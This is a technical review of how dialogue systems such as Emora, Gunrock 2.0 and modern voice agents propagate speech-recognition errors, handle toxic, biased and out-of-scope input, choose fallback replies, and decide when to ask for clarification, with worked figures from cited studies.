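# Cascading errors and toxic input in dialogue systems, and the fallback replies that guard against them

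## How a dialogue system is put together and when it falls back

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in writing or speech. Examples include customer-service chatbots, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and general assistants such as ChatGPT. Most consist of several components, each with its own input and output. For example, one component turns the user's speech into text and another composes the reply. This design lets engineers build and replace components separately, but if an early component gets a word wrong, the later ones treat it as correct and pass the error on. Engineers call this a cascading error.

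Users cause a different kind of problem when they send insults or sexual remarks, or ask questions that take a prejudice for granted, because an ordinary friendly reply to such a message can do harm. Designers guard against both kinds of problem with a fallback reply, which the system sends in place of its normal reply when it cannot or should not answer normally. The simplest example is "I'm not sure about that."

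### One turn through Emora

Emora is a socialbot, a dialogue system for open-ended chat. A team at Emory University built it for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams, in which owners of Alexa devices talked to the socialbots and rated each conversation from one to five. In *Emora*, Finch, Finch and colleagues (2020) present a simulated conversation modelled on real ones. It opens with a question about whether the coronavirus has changed the user's life, and the user answers, "Yeah my school has online courses now."

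Automatic speech recognition (ASR) first turns the user's speech into text. Emora used Alexa's recogniser, which passed on the most likely transcription and a list of alternatives. Several small language analysis programs then label the text. One scores its sentiment, and another compares every run of words with an index of more than 3.7 million names of people, films, places and other things. A classifier assigns a topic and an intent, which is what the user is trying to do, such as agree, ask something or change the subject. Amazon's intent classifier often labelled a disagreement as a wish to change the subject, so the team added its own "Reject" label for users who disagreed but were happy to go on.

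The dialogue manager then picks the reply. Emora's is a state machine, a map of the points a conversation can reach and the permitted moves between them. The message about school matches a move into a subtopic on remote learning. The dialogue manager records in a table that the user is a student and that the classes are remote, and saves its place in the larger conversation about the pandemic so it can come back later. It then selects a handwritten line: "Oh, are you liking your online classes?" For other subjects, it hands the conversation to a topic handler, a component with its own states and data for, say, sports or pets. The sports handler has a database of recent games and player statistics.

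An Amazon service checks the reply for profanity and other sensitive content before anyone hears it. If the service flags the text, Emora replaces it with a randomly chosen generic line. Otherwise the text goes to speech synthesis, and the system stores what it has recorded about the user for later turns.

That stored record shows how an error can cascade. Suppose the user had said "my son's school" and the recogniser had dropped "son's". Every later component would have worked correctly, but on the wrong sentence. The table would have listed the user as a student, and several turns later, as in the printed conversation, the system would have puzzled this parent by saying "I remember you saying something about being a student". Someone reading only that turn could not have found the error.

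The profanity check deserves a closer look, because the literature has misreported it. Shrivastava, Dhole and colleagues (2020), in *Saying No is An Art*, cite Emora as a precedent for falling back when the user's query might be toxic, biased or profane. Finch and colleagues describe no such thing. Their check reads Emora's own reply, and they mention no check on the user's words. (Uncooperative users do turn up in the evaluation, where the team discards very short conversations to reduce the noise from them.)

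The two checks catch different things. If a user made a racist remark and the dialogue manager replied "For sure," one of the acknowledgements in the sample conversation, the check on the reply would find nothing wrong, because the words are harmless on their own. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), Amazon's overview of an earlier round of the competition, lists among the difficulties of detection that a remark can look innocuous alone but be offensive in context.

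*Gunrock 2.0* (Liang, Chau and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that screens the user's message with a classifier and a word list before any language analysis. The system separately checks content from the internet for profanity before putting it in a reply.

### The chain in 2026

A present-day voice agent has a similar structure, but a language model handles most of what Emora's dialogue manager and topic handlers did. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. The agent transcribes the user's speech, checks the input and routes it to the language model, which can search for information and use tools. The agent then checks the model's draft reply and converts it to speech.

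In *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a voice agent that acts as a hospital receptionist. Suppose a caller wants an appointment on Tuesday. The agent treats the caller's turn as over after 700 milliseconds of silence. The speech recogniser typically delivers its final transcript in about a third of a second, and the language model then takes about as long to begin answering. If the model needs facts it doesn't have, such as a doctor's free slots, it outputs a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding program to run a function that looks them up. The program returns the result, and the model uses it to write its answer. A buffer collects the words and sends each complete sentence to speech synthesis while the model is still writing the next one. In a test of the streaming stages, the first sound came after 755 milliseconds.

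The checks and the routing surround this core. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, a customer-support agent receives the request "Can you solve 2x + 3 = 11 for me?" A separate model labels it as maths homework, and the program blocks it before the main model runs. Routing means sending a message to the part of the system that can deal with it, such as billing or bookings. This doesn't require a large model. In the deployed voice assistant that *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) examines, small classifiers routed requests more accurately and much faster than language models did. An output check examines the draft answer, as Amazon's service did for Emora. It has more to do than that service did, because Emora's team had written most of the possible replies by hand, while nobody has read a language model's reply before the model produces it.

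That last check delays the reply, because the system has to hold back the sound until it has checked the whole answer. This loses the time saved by the buffer, which lets the caller hear the first sentence before the system has generated the last one. Designers disagree about where to put the checks, and many use several layers.

Some newer systems drop all or part of the chain. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes a move towards speech-to-speech models, which take in sound and produce sound with no written transcript in between. They cut the delay and keep information that a transcript loses, probably including tone of voice. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, another developers' guide, covers the chain, speech-to-speech models and a third design, in which a live voice model talks with the user and delegates the reasoning to a separate system. It recommends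 the chain for developers who want to inspect the text at each stage, for instance to run policy checks before the agent responds and to generate speech only from an approved answer. A speech-to-speech model can still misunderstand a word, but it leaves no transcript in which to find the mistake, so anyone who has to trace errors or screen messages has a strong reason to keep the chain.

### Toxic, profane, biased and out-of-scope messages

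Designers of an input check have to decide what it is for. The label "inappropriate" is too vague because people apply it to messages that should be handled quite differently.

Toxic input is a message that is insulting, hateful, threatening or sexually harassing, with or without swear words. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) gives "you're useless, you keep making the same mistake" as an example of an insult. This message is abusive without containing swear words, but the user's complaint may well be legitimate, because a cascading error could have made the system give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

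Profane input contains swear words but may be friendly. A user who writes "this recipe is fucking brilliant" is thanking the assistant. Such messages are common enough to make a simple word filter unreliable. Zeng and colleagues searched 777,453 English conversations with language models for patterns of hostile wording, then had another model judge samples of the hits. Of 78 hits on the profanity patterns, the model judged 9 to be hostile speech aimed at the assistant.

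A biased query takes a prejudice about a group for granted, often in polite words. Any direct answer to "Could you tell me, please, why Asian people are such bad drivers?" accepts the premise. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), a collection of test messages for hate-speech detectors, has a separate category for hate phrased as a question. Filters can easily miss such questions. *CASPR* (2021) describes a later Alexa Prize socialbot whose designers treated all factual questions as harmless because their list of sensitive phrases was flagging too many innocent ones. The question about drivers is phrased as a factual question, so this rule could let it through.

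An out-of-scope query is a request that the system was not built to handle. Even a clearly worded one can be hard to identify because it may closely resemble a supported request. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected requests for 150 supported tasks and 1,200 requests that fit none of them. For example, sending a text to one's mother is supported, but "Create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope.

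### Counting the mistakes

A safety classifier is a model that labels a user's message, or a draft reply, as safe or unsafe. If it flags the delighted cook, that is a false alarm. If it passes the question about drivers, that is a miss. Two ratios measure how often each happens:

- precision = unsafe messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged
- recall = unsafe messages flagged ÷ all unsafe messages

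The profanity patterns above had a precision of 9 in 78, or 11.5%. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to read the messages the detector did not flag. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 turns that neither their patterns nor a second detector had flagged, and found 4 missed cases. That sample is too small to estimate how often misses happen.

The same ratios apply to out-of-scope queries, with "out of scope" in place of "unsafe". In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) ran two kinds of model on the test portion of the Larson collection, which has 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. They trained RoBERTa, a small model, on labelled examples of every task, and gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, only the list of tasks. They report recall and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the other ratios can be calculated from those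 figures.

| Model | Out-of-scope queries caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 581 | 419 | about 11 | 58.1% | about 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 856 | 144 | about 158 | 85.6% | about 84% |

Claude missed about a third as many out-of-scope queries but raised more than ten times as many false alarms. Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Larson and colleagues argue that misses are worse because the user gets a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only leads to a request to try again or a note on what the system covers. That seems right for a banking assistant, but it applies poorly to toxic input, where a false alarm can mean rebuking someone who has done nothing wrong.

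### The four occasions for a fallback reply

Shrivastava and colleagues list out-of-scope queries, cascading errors and toxic queries as reasons to keep a fallback reply ready, and add software failure in a footnote. Gunrock 2.0 had a different response for each of the four.

If a query is out of scope, the user needs to know that the system can't handle it and, ideally, what the system can do. When Gunrock 2.0 had no answer to a question of opinion, it replied, "Good question, I haven't thought about that before." That reply keeps a chat going, but it would be useless at a bank because the customer still wouldn't know whether to rephrase the request or call a branch.

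A dialogue system needs to repair errors that arise inside its chain of components. When the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcription was low, Gunrock 2.0 skipped the rest of the analysis and asked the user to repeat the sentence.

A reply to toxic input has to set a boundary. Gunrock 2.0 responded to profanity by telling the user the topic was inappropriate and proposing another. This approach is too broad by the definitions above, because a filter for swear words also blocks friendly users who swear.

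The last occasion for a fallback is software failure. When the whole system crashed, Gunrock 2.0 said "My bad, I lost my train of thought" and offered a choice between trying again and changing the subject. Liang and colleagues wanted users to know that the system was at fault. If only a topic handler had failed, and the analysis had already labelled the message as an expression of liking, the system replied "Awesome, I like that too", without telling the user about the failure.

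A fallback reply meant for one situation can do harm in another. "Could you say that again?" is the right response to a garbled sentence, but after an insult it invites the user to repeat the insult. A notice that the assistant handles only banking helps someone who asked about football. If the recogniser has garbled a request to transfer money, the same notice wrongly implies that the system can't make the transfer, and the customer may give up. If a transcription error triggers a rebuke, the system blames the user for words they never said.

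So the system has to identify why it is falling back, but the signal that triggers the fallback often doesn't reveal the reason. In the assistant studied in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, fallbacks were defined by confidence thresholds in the speech and language components. A low score can come from either a clear request for something unsupported or a supported request made in a noisy kitchen. A better record of causes at least helps the people who maintain the system. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a large-scale assistant that logs the trigger of every fallback and separates infrastructure failures, such as a timeout, from policy failures, such as having no permitted action to offer, because different people have to fix them.

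## Finding where an error starts and how far it spreads

A fallback log records where processing stopped, but the error may have started several components earlier. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) mixed background chatter into recordings of smart-home commands. In one recording, the user says "Heat down", but the speech recogniser outputs "Feet down". The language model that turns this text into a command then produces an instruction to deactivate an object called "feet".

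A recogniser compares many possible transcriptions before choosing one, and "heat down" was probably among them. It usually passes on only the chosen transcription as plain text, without the alternatives, their scores or the audio, so later components can't distinguish "feet" from a word in a perfectly clear recording. Emora's recogniser also supplied a list of alternatives, and many recognisers supply a confidence score, but these help only if a later component uses them.

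A transcript can lose information even when every word in it is right. *Are Neural Open-Domain Dialog Systems Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2020) tested a chatbot on picking the right reply out of five. Removing the punctuation from the user's messages lowered its accuracy from 73.7% to 69.7%. On a smaller set of conversations that people had read aloud, using actual speech recognition transcripts lowered it from 76.3% to 65.6%. In one exchange, the user mentioned a cost of $110 million, the transcript contained the words "hungry and 10 medium", and the chatbot replied about food.

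If the information is gone, warning the language model about possible mistakes shouldn't bring it back. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) tested a warning in the prompt that the question came from a speech recogniser, might contain errors and should be read for its original intent. They scored answers by F1, which here measures the overlap between an answer's text and the correct answer. The warning changed F1 by less than 0.01 for three of the four language models and lowered it by 0.037 for the fourth.

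### Why multiplying the accuracies misleads

Writers usually show how errors build up by multiplying the accuracy of each component. If a chain has five components and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.95^5, or 77%. Nearly one turn in four then contains a mistake, although every component looks accurate on its own.

This is a good reason not to test components only separately, but it poorly predicts how many bad replies users will get. It assumes that errors are independent, that every error ruins the reply and that no later component repairs an error.

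Errors tend to fall on the same turns, because a loud kitchen or a rambling sentence causes trouble for several components at once. If five components each fail on 5% of turns, the share of turns without mistakes can range from 75%, when no two fail on the same turn, to 95%, when all five fail on exactly the same turns. The 77% found by multiplying their success rates is near the bottom of that range, so the true share is higher when errors cluster.

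Many errors are also harmless. Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026), in *VākQA*, collected 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu and gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both as correct text and as machine transcripts. The better of their two speech recognisers had a word error rate of 30%, or about two errors in an average seven-word question. Even so, 83.3% of the answers scored the same as with correct text, while 11.9% scored worse and 4.8% scored better. A faulty transcript can hardly add information, so the improvements are probably mostly due to chance variation in the answers and the scoring, which must also explain some of the 11.9% that scored worse.

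The remaining errors can ruin the answer. The recogniser turned "What causes ringworm?" into a question that means roughly "Is Samar caused by hunting?", and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus". The word error rate counts this error the same as a harmless misspelling.

For two components, A followed by B, the full calculation is:

P(result right) = P(A right) × P(B right when A is right) + P(A wrong) × P(B right when A is wrong)

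Simple multiplication keeps only the first term. The second term covers harmless errors and repairs. Engineers can't calculate it from B's test scores because they normally test B on correct input.

*A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (2026) measures both terms in a chain unrelated to dialogue. One program tags each word of Irabu, a language of southern Japan, as a noun, a verb and so on. A second program uses the tag to label the word's meaning and grammatical role. The first program tagged 371 of 405 words correctly. The second then correctly labelled 96.0% of the correctly tagged words, but only 21.8% of the mistagged words. Overall accuracy is 0.916 × 0.960 + 0.084 × 0.218, or about 90%, compared with 88% from the first term alone.

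A version of the second program that received no tags got 49.4% of those mistagged words right. A wrong tag was therefore much worse than none, and the damage on 34 words cancelled nearly all the benefit of correct tags on the other 371. This is a good argument for letting a component withhold its output when its confidence is low.

### The oracle test

One way to locate errors is to read bad replies and note which component caused each. *Alquist 3.0* (2020), which describes another Alexa Prize socialbot, used this method and traced 44% of errors to topic switching, 28% to intent recognition and 4% to the dialogue manager. Such a count shows where mistakes occur, but not how much fixing one component would improve the replies, because another component might still spoil them.

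An oracle test measures that directly. It replaces one component's output with the correct output and leaves the rest of the chain alone. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, set out a version in which paid workers supply the corrections. For a simple chain the procedure is:

1. Run the whole chain on a set of test inputs and score the final results.
2. Correct the first component's output by hand, run the remaining components on it and score the results again. The gain is the loss due to the first component.
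3. Keep that correction, correct the next component's output as well, and repeat down the chain.
4. Charge whatever is still missing from a perfect score to the last component, which by now has had perfect input.

The Telugu study tested a real chain that transcribes a spoken question, translates it into English and passes the translation to Gemini for an answer. Gemini also scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer.

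| Input to the language model | Mean score | Gain over the row above | Component charged with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine transcript, machine translation | 2.51 | – | – |
| Correct transcript, machine translation | 2.74 | 0.23 | Speech recogniser |
| Correct transcript, human translation | 3.52 | 0.78 | Translator |
| (A perfect score) | 5.00 | 1.48 | Language model |

Translation lowers the score more than three times as much as speech recognition does. An engineer who looked only at the 30% word error rate would probably have worked on the wrong component. The last row overstates the language model's share of the loss, because the judge was on average 0.28 points harsher than human raters.

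The result holds only for this chain. Gemini reads Telugu well, so removing the translator raises the score from 2.51 to 3.40. With Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, removing it lowers the score from 1.70 to 1.38. A team that changes its language model should therefore repeat the test, even if nothing else has changed.

The order of the corrections can matter too. Akkiraju and colleagues also tried a weaker recogniser. Correcting its transcripts gains 0.54 points in a chain without a translator but only 0.30 in a chain with one, presumably because the translator spoils many of the same questions as the recogniser. With the better recogniser, the gain is 0.23 either way. When losses overlap like this, a component's share has no single true figure, so the corrections need to be tested both singly and together.

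Nushi and colleagues found that correcting an early mistake could worsen the output of a system that writes captions for photographs. The system's first component lists the objects in the picture, its second drafts captions from the list alone, and its third ranks the drafts against the picture. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse. The second component gave a low probability to a sentence about a bear in glasses, so it wrote about a person instead. When a later component depends on an earlier one's mistakes, a correction can do harm until someone adjusts both.

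Across 1,000 photographs, correcting the first component improved the captions by 18%, the second by 3% and the third by 27%. The designers had expected the first component to matter most.

The method needs a correct output that a person can write down. This is easy for a transcript but harder for an agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), language models that were instead given an agent's log and asked what went wrong were right between about 2% and 21% of the time, depending on the measure.

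Replacing parts works better for agents as well. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes an earlier method that changes an intermediate state of the agent and checks whether the failure disappears. *DAAF* (2026) swaps a part of the agent for a tested replacement and rates how responsible the part is for the failure by how much the result changes. On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, the part it ranked first was the faulty one in 81% of cases. The replacements repaired 63% of the failures and broke about 3% of the tasks that had worked before.

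### What transcription errors cost a voice system

Jung and Choi ran an oracle test at eight levels of noise. They converted 1,500 written Korean questions to synthetic speech and added noise to seven of the eight versions. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the audio. Four language models then answered using the transcript and the correct text of a passage containing the answer.

In quiet conditions Whisper got about 3% of characters wrong, which barely lowered the scores. The smallest model's F1 fell from 0.819 with the correct question to 0.813 with Whisper's transcript. The passage probably helped, since it limits what the question can be about. In the loudest noise, Whisper got half the characters wrong, and each model reached only 63% to 71% of its score with correct text.

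These losses are similar for models of very different ability. With correct questions, the weakest model scored 0.663 and the strongest 0.870. In the loudest noise, the strongest model scored only 0.586, lower than the weakest did with correct questions. A better language model would raise the scores at every noise level, but it wouldn't make up for the bad transcripts.

The average also doesn't show how small an error can ruin a question. In Korean, each written character is one syllable, and in many words of Chinese origin each syllable has its own meaning. One wrong character can turn a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the "first" dynasty. Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, and the smallest model's F1 on these was 0.647, well below its 0.819 for correct text overall. The two sets of questions differ, so some of the gap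 may have other causes. Most of the errors were in content words, where the score was slightly lower than for errors in grammatical particles.

In English, a similar problem arises with names, dates and booking codes. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 tasks such as rebooking a flight. A simulated caller spoke to each agent, and a task counted as completed only if the agent left the company's database in exactly the right state. A transcript with one wrong character in a confirmation code has a near-perfect word error rate, but the agent can't find the booking. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore also measured how often the recogniser got such key details right.

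Among the seven agents that were chains with a separate recogniser, accuracy on key details had a correlation of 0.93 with the rate of completed tasks. Agents below 70% accuracy on key details completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 60% for the others.

There are only seven systems, and they also differ in their language models, so a company that paid for a good recogniser may have paid for a good language model too. An oracle test that gave every agent the correct transcript would separate the recogniser's effect from the language model's. Still, the result is consistent with the Korean one, and it suggests that scoring a recogniser on the words the task depends on would be an easy way to improve its evaluation.

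### Whether a single speech model removes the problem

If the harm comes from passing on text, one remedy is a model that processes the sound directly. Choi and colleagues compared such models with chains built from Whisper and language models of the same size. The speech model turned "Heat down" into the correct command. In the loudest chatter, the larger speech model produced exactly the right smart-home command 55% of the time, compared with 45% for the chain.

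Noise still made the speech model much less accurate. On a second dataset, with moderately loud chatter, it identified what the user wanted 32 points less accurately than it did with correct text, while the chain lost about 41 points. The speech model also made a different kind of mistake. When a user asked for rap music, it correctly chose to play music but set the genre to rock, while the chain got the request right. Working directly from audio had no consistent advantage for exact values such as names and genres.

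Jung and Choi's comparison also favours direct audio. On clean speech, the speech model had an F1 of 0.850 and the matching chain 0.813. Perfect transcription would have raised the chain only to 0.819, so most of the speech model's lead can't come from avoiding transcription errors. Its language part was probably better at the task. The results in noise are more persuasive, because the speech model lost 26% of its clean score while the chain lost 36%.

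The clearest evidence for processing audio directly comes from accented speech. When Bogavelli and colleagues gave the simulated caller a French accent, the chains completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average, while none of the three speech-to-speech models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy. When they added café noise to the accent, the chains lost 19 points and the speech-to-speech models lost at most 5. On clean audio, however, the best chain and the best speech-to-speech model both completed 74% of the tasks.

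Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, argues that many speech models are really chains in disguise. The argument starts from the extra information that sound offers over its transcript for a given task:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. A sarcastic tone makes ΔI large if the task is to detect sarcasm. If the task is to sort news stories by topic, ΔI is close to zero. Billa hypothesizes that in such cases a speech model and a chain that uses the same language model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

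Billa tested this by comparing a speech model called Ultravox with a chain of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B, the language model inside Ultravox. Both systems sorted news stories into four topics. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of these joint errors the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the language model and better transcription could not have prevented it. For instance, both systems filed a story about iTunes under business instead of technology.

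Billa also removed the text-encoding directions from Ultravox's internal states, and the model's accuracy on the news task fell from 83% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Ultravox therefore seems to build and depend on something like an internal transcript, so a misheard word can still cause errors in everything that follows.

This doesn't hold for all speech models. Qwen2-Audio gave the same answers as its matching chain much less often. Sorting news is also easy to do from a transcript, because a few keywords identify the topic. In recognising emotions in dialogue from a television series, the rate at which Ultravox and its chain gave the same wrong answer fell to 68%.

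Billa's results on noise contradict the others. With chatter as loud as the speech, Billa's strongest chain lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the tasks. Choi and colleagues used the same recogniser and a similar kind of noise and found the opposite. The most likely explanation is that they tested a newer speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on commands in which a single wrong word matters. Billa's speech models were older, and Billa added noise to questions spoken by synthetic voices.

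In the Telugu study, Gemini scored 3.28 when it received the audio directly, 3.40 with transcripts from the better recogniser and 3.09 with transcripts from the weaker one. So whether direct audio works better than transcripts depends partly on how good the recogniser is.

For noisy lines and accented callers, the newer evidence favours giving the model audio directly instead of a transcript, provided that the system confirms exact values with the user. However, errors are harder to trace without a transcript. When asked about the state fruit of Telangana, Gemini named a festival instead. The Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike, but Akkiraju and colleagues could only infer from the wrong answer that Gemini had confused them.

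### Errors that spread from turn to turn

Any of these systems can also carry an error into later turns, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) suggests how the error can even lead to new mistakes by the recogniser. A nonsensical reply leaves the user unsure what to say, so the user pauses. After a long pause, the system is more likely to cut off the user's next sentence, which makes another transcription error more likely.

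In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) studied how errors build up in Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's socialbot for the Alexa Prize. They looked at the part of the bot that used a small language model, GPT-2 medium, to chat about everyday life. A human annotator checked a random sample of 100 exchanges and found the user's message unclear in 22 of them, because of transcription errors, background noise or the user's wording. The bot was significantly more likely to make things up after unclear messages, often by replying as if the user had said something more predictable.

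The bot's reply contained an error in 53 of the 100 exchanges. The rate was 46% where the user was clear and not already dissatisfied, and it works out at 68% in the remaining 31 exchanges. Unclear input therefore made errors more common, but perfect speech recognition would not have prevented most of them. A current language model would make far fewer errors, so these rates are a poor guide to systems in 2026. The tendency to fill a gap with something plausible is more likely to have persisted.

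Only 8 of the 53 errors led users to express dissatisfaction immediately, and some users instead patiently explained to the bot how the world works. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) found much the same in people's homes over a month, where participants reacted aloud to 87 of 632 errors, or 14%. They reacted more often when Alexa did or said something wrong than when it failed to respond. A team that waits for complaints will therefore miss most errors, especially failures to respond.

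The complaints that do arrive are often about something other than misunderstood intent. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted 621 cases of dissatisfaction with recent audio models. Misunderstood intent accounted for 13%, while more than half mentioned the quality of the conversation, such as overly long replies to simple questions.

See and Manning nonetheless tried to use dissatisfaction as a warning signal. They trained a model to predict whether a draft reply would lead the user to complain or leave. Its predictions correlated with whether the user was already dissatisfied, but not significantly with whether the reply contained an error. It still helped somewhat in choosing between drafts. When it picked one of 20 possible replies, an evaluator preferred its choice to a random one in 46% of cases and preferred the random one in 36%.

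According to Stanford's own summary of the project, longer discussions eventually reached a point where the bot's reply didn't quite make sense, and it was then hard for either the user or the bot to get the conversation back on track. If the user had already expressed dissatisfaction that the bot hadn't dealt with, the next error was more likely to lead the user to criticize the bot, say something offensive or end the conversation. See and Manning found that these users were more likely to be offensive even after a good reply. However, the study shows only a correlation, and some of these users may have been hostile from the start.

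## Deciding when an uncertain input should stop the chain

A dialogue system can stop an error from spreading if it notices a doubtful input before acting on it. Suppose a smart-home assistant receives the transcript "feet down" with a low confidence score. It can accept the transcript and search for a device called "feet", or silently change the text to "heat down", the closest command it supports. It can ask, "Should I turn the heating down?" or tell the user which devices it controls. It can also stay silent, in case the words came from a television. *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (2013) models a spoken dialogue system mathematically. Its repairs include asking for a repeat, stating the assumed request aloud and ignoring the user. It also has a troubleshooting action for when the speech recogniser seems to be broken.

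### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the system's interpretation is right, W the cost of a wrong action and A the cost of asking, which includes the user's time and irritation. If the system proceeds, it loses nothing with probability p and W with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it asks, it pays A either way, assuming that the answer settles the matter. It should therefore ask when

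(1 − p) × W > A, or equivalently p < 1 − A/W

The confidence threshold for asking should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If playing the wrong song is five times as bad as asking the user a question, the system should ask when its probability of being right, p, is below 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. If sending money to the wrong person is 50 times as bad, it should ask when p is below 0.98. An assistant that is 90% sure should therefore play the song but ask the user to confirm the transfer.

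In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived a more general version that includes the option of doing nothing. He developed it for LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. Let p now be the chance that the user wants the service, and S the loss from ignoring a user who does. The expected loss is then p × S for staying silent, A for asking, and (1 − p) × W for acting. With S = 4, W = 5 and A = 1, for example, the program should stay silent when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.80, and act when it is above 0.80.

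Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that a failure to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. LookOut let users specify how harmful each error was or set the two thresholds themselves.

The p in these formulas is the chance that the system has understood the request, which can be high even when the transcript is poor. Paek and Horvitz (2013), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, describe an experimental receptionist program they built at Microsoft around 2000. A visitor asked it to contact Fred Smith, and the recogniser produced "I am here to visit Fred Smith way you contact in". The program combined the recogniser's confidence with its estimate of what the visitor wanted, and correctly replied that it would call Fred Smith. A threshold on the transcript alone might have stopped the request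 unnecessarily.

An answer often doesn't settle the matter, since the recogniser can mishear it too. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume that it does. For each possible question, the paper's method estimates the value of the best action after each likely answer, averages these values and subtracts the value of the best action available now. The system asks only if this gain exceeds the penalty for asking. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the system is.

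Dong and colleagues tested this method with language models on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correctly guessed animal. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost. The confidence thresholds needed separate tuning for each combination. The method still depends on the language model's probability estimates, and an overconfident model will ask too few questions under any of these rules.

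A wrong action does little harm if the user can easily reverse it, so a music player can often announce the song and start it without asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to household planning. Its method asked a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained in clarification, and satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better. When users could easily correct an action afterwards, asking first was not always efficient.

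Asking a question about one task can also use attention that another task may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers this problem for a person supervising several tasks at once. If the agent can find the missing information itself, the person stays free to help elsewhere.

People follow the rule only loosely. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 118 participants how they would respond to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The average rating for asking which cabinet was about 20 points higher out of 100 when the room had two cabinets instead of one. A third cabinet made no further difference, although it lowers the chance of guessing right from a half to a third. Raising the stakes, for instance to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, had a much smaller effect than introducing the uncertainty. The situations were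 imagined, but the results are a reason not to base the threshold for a bank transfer on when people ask for clarification.

### Thresholds and silent corrections in the Alexa Prize

In the 2018 Alexa Prize, the socialbots Iris and Slugbot asked the user to clarify when the recogniser's confidence in a word or sentence fell below a threshold. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* warns that too many such requests create a "high friction experience", though it gives no figures. The cost rule also suggests asking sparingly in casual chat, because W is small when a misunderstanding usually leads to nothing worse than an odd remark, and each further question probably irritates the user more than the one before.

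Several teams kept a list of possible transcriptions so that later components could recover from a bad first choice. Gunrock, the winner that year and the predecessor of Gunrock 2.0, corrected the transcript by sound. Yu, Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Gunrock*, give the example of a user who recommends a film and whose words reach the system as "stars born is good". The correction takes four steps:

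1. Pick out the noun phrases in the transcript.
2. Convert each into a code for its pronunciation, so that similar-sounding phrases have similar or identical codes.
3. Compare the codes with those of likely names, in this case the titles of popular films.
4. Replace the phrase if a code matches.

Gunrock then replied, "Yes I remember watching a star is born." This reply repeated the corrected title, so the user could object without answering a separate question. For more certainty, the system could ask whether the user meant the film released in a given year with a given actor.

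Silent correction can also create an error. If a user names an obscure film that sounds like a famous one, a system that corrects against a list of popular titles will substitute the famous one, and later components will receive a plausible title with no sign that it was in doubt. Yu and colleagues used word timing to screen out some false corrections, but they don't report how often the corrections were right.

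An input can be bad even if every word in it is correct and has a high confidence score. For example, Alexa's recogniser sometimes stopped listening when a user paused, leaving a fragment such as "I think it's". Liang and colleagues therefore gave Gunrock 2.0 a separate check for unfinished sentences and for hesitations such as "let me think", and the system asked those users to repeat what they had said.

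### Finding words that the transcript leaves out

A recogniser gives confidence scores only to the words it outputs, so a dropped word has no score. When "my son's school" became "my school" in the earlier example, both remaining words could have scored near the maximum, in which case no threshold would have stopped the sentence.

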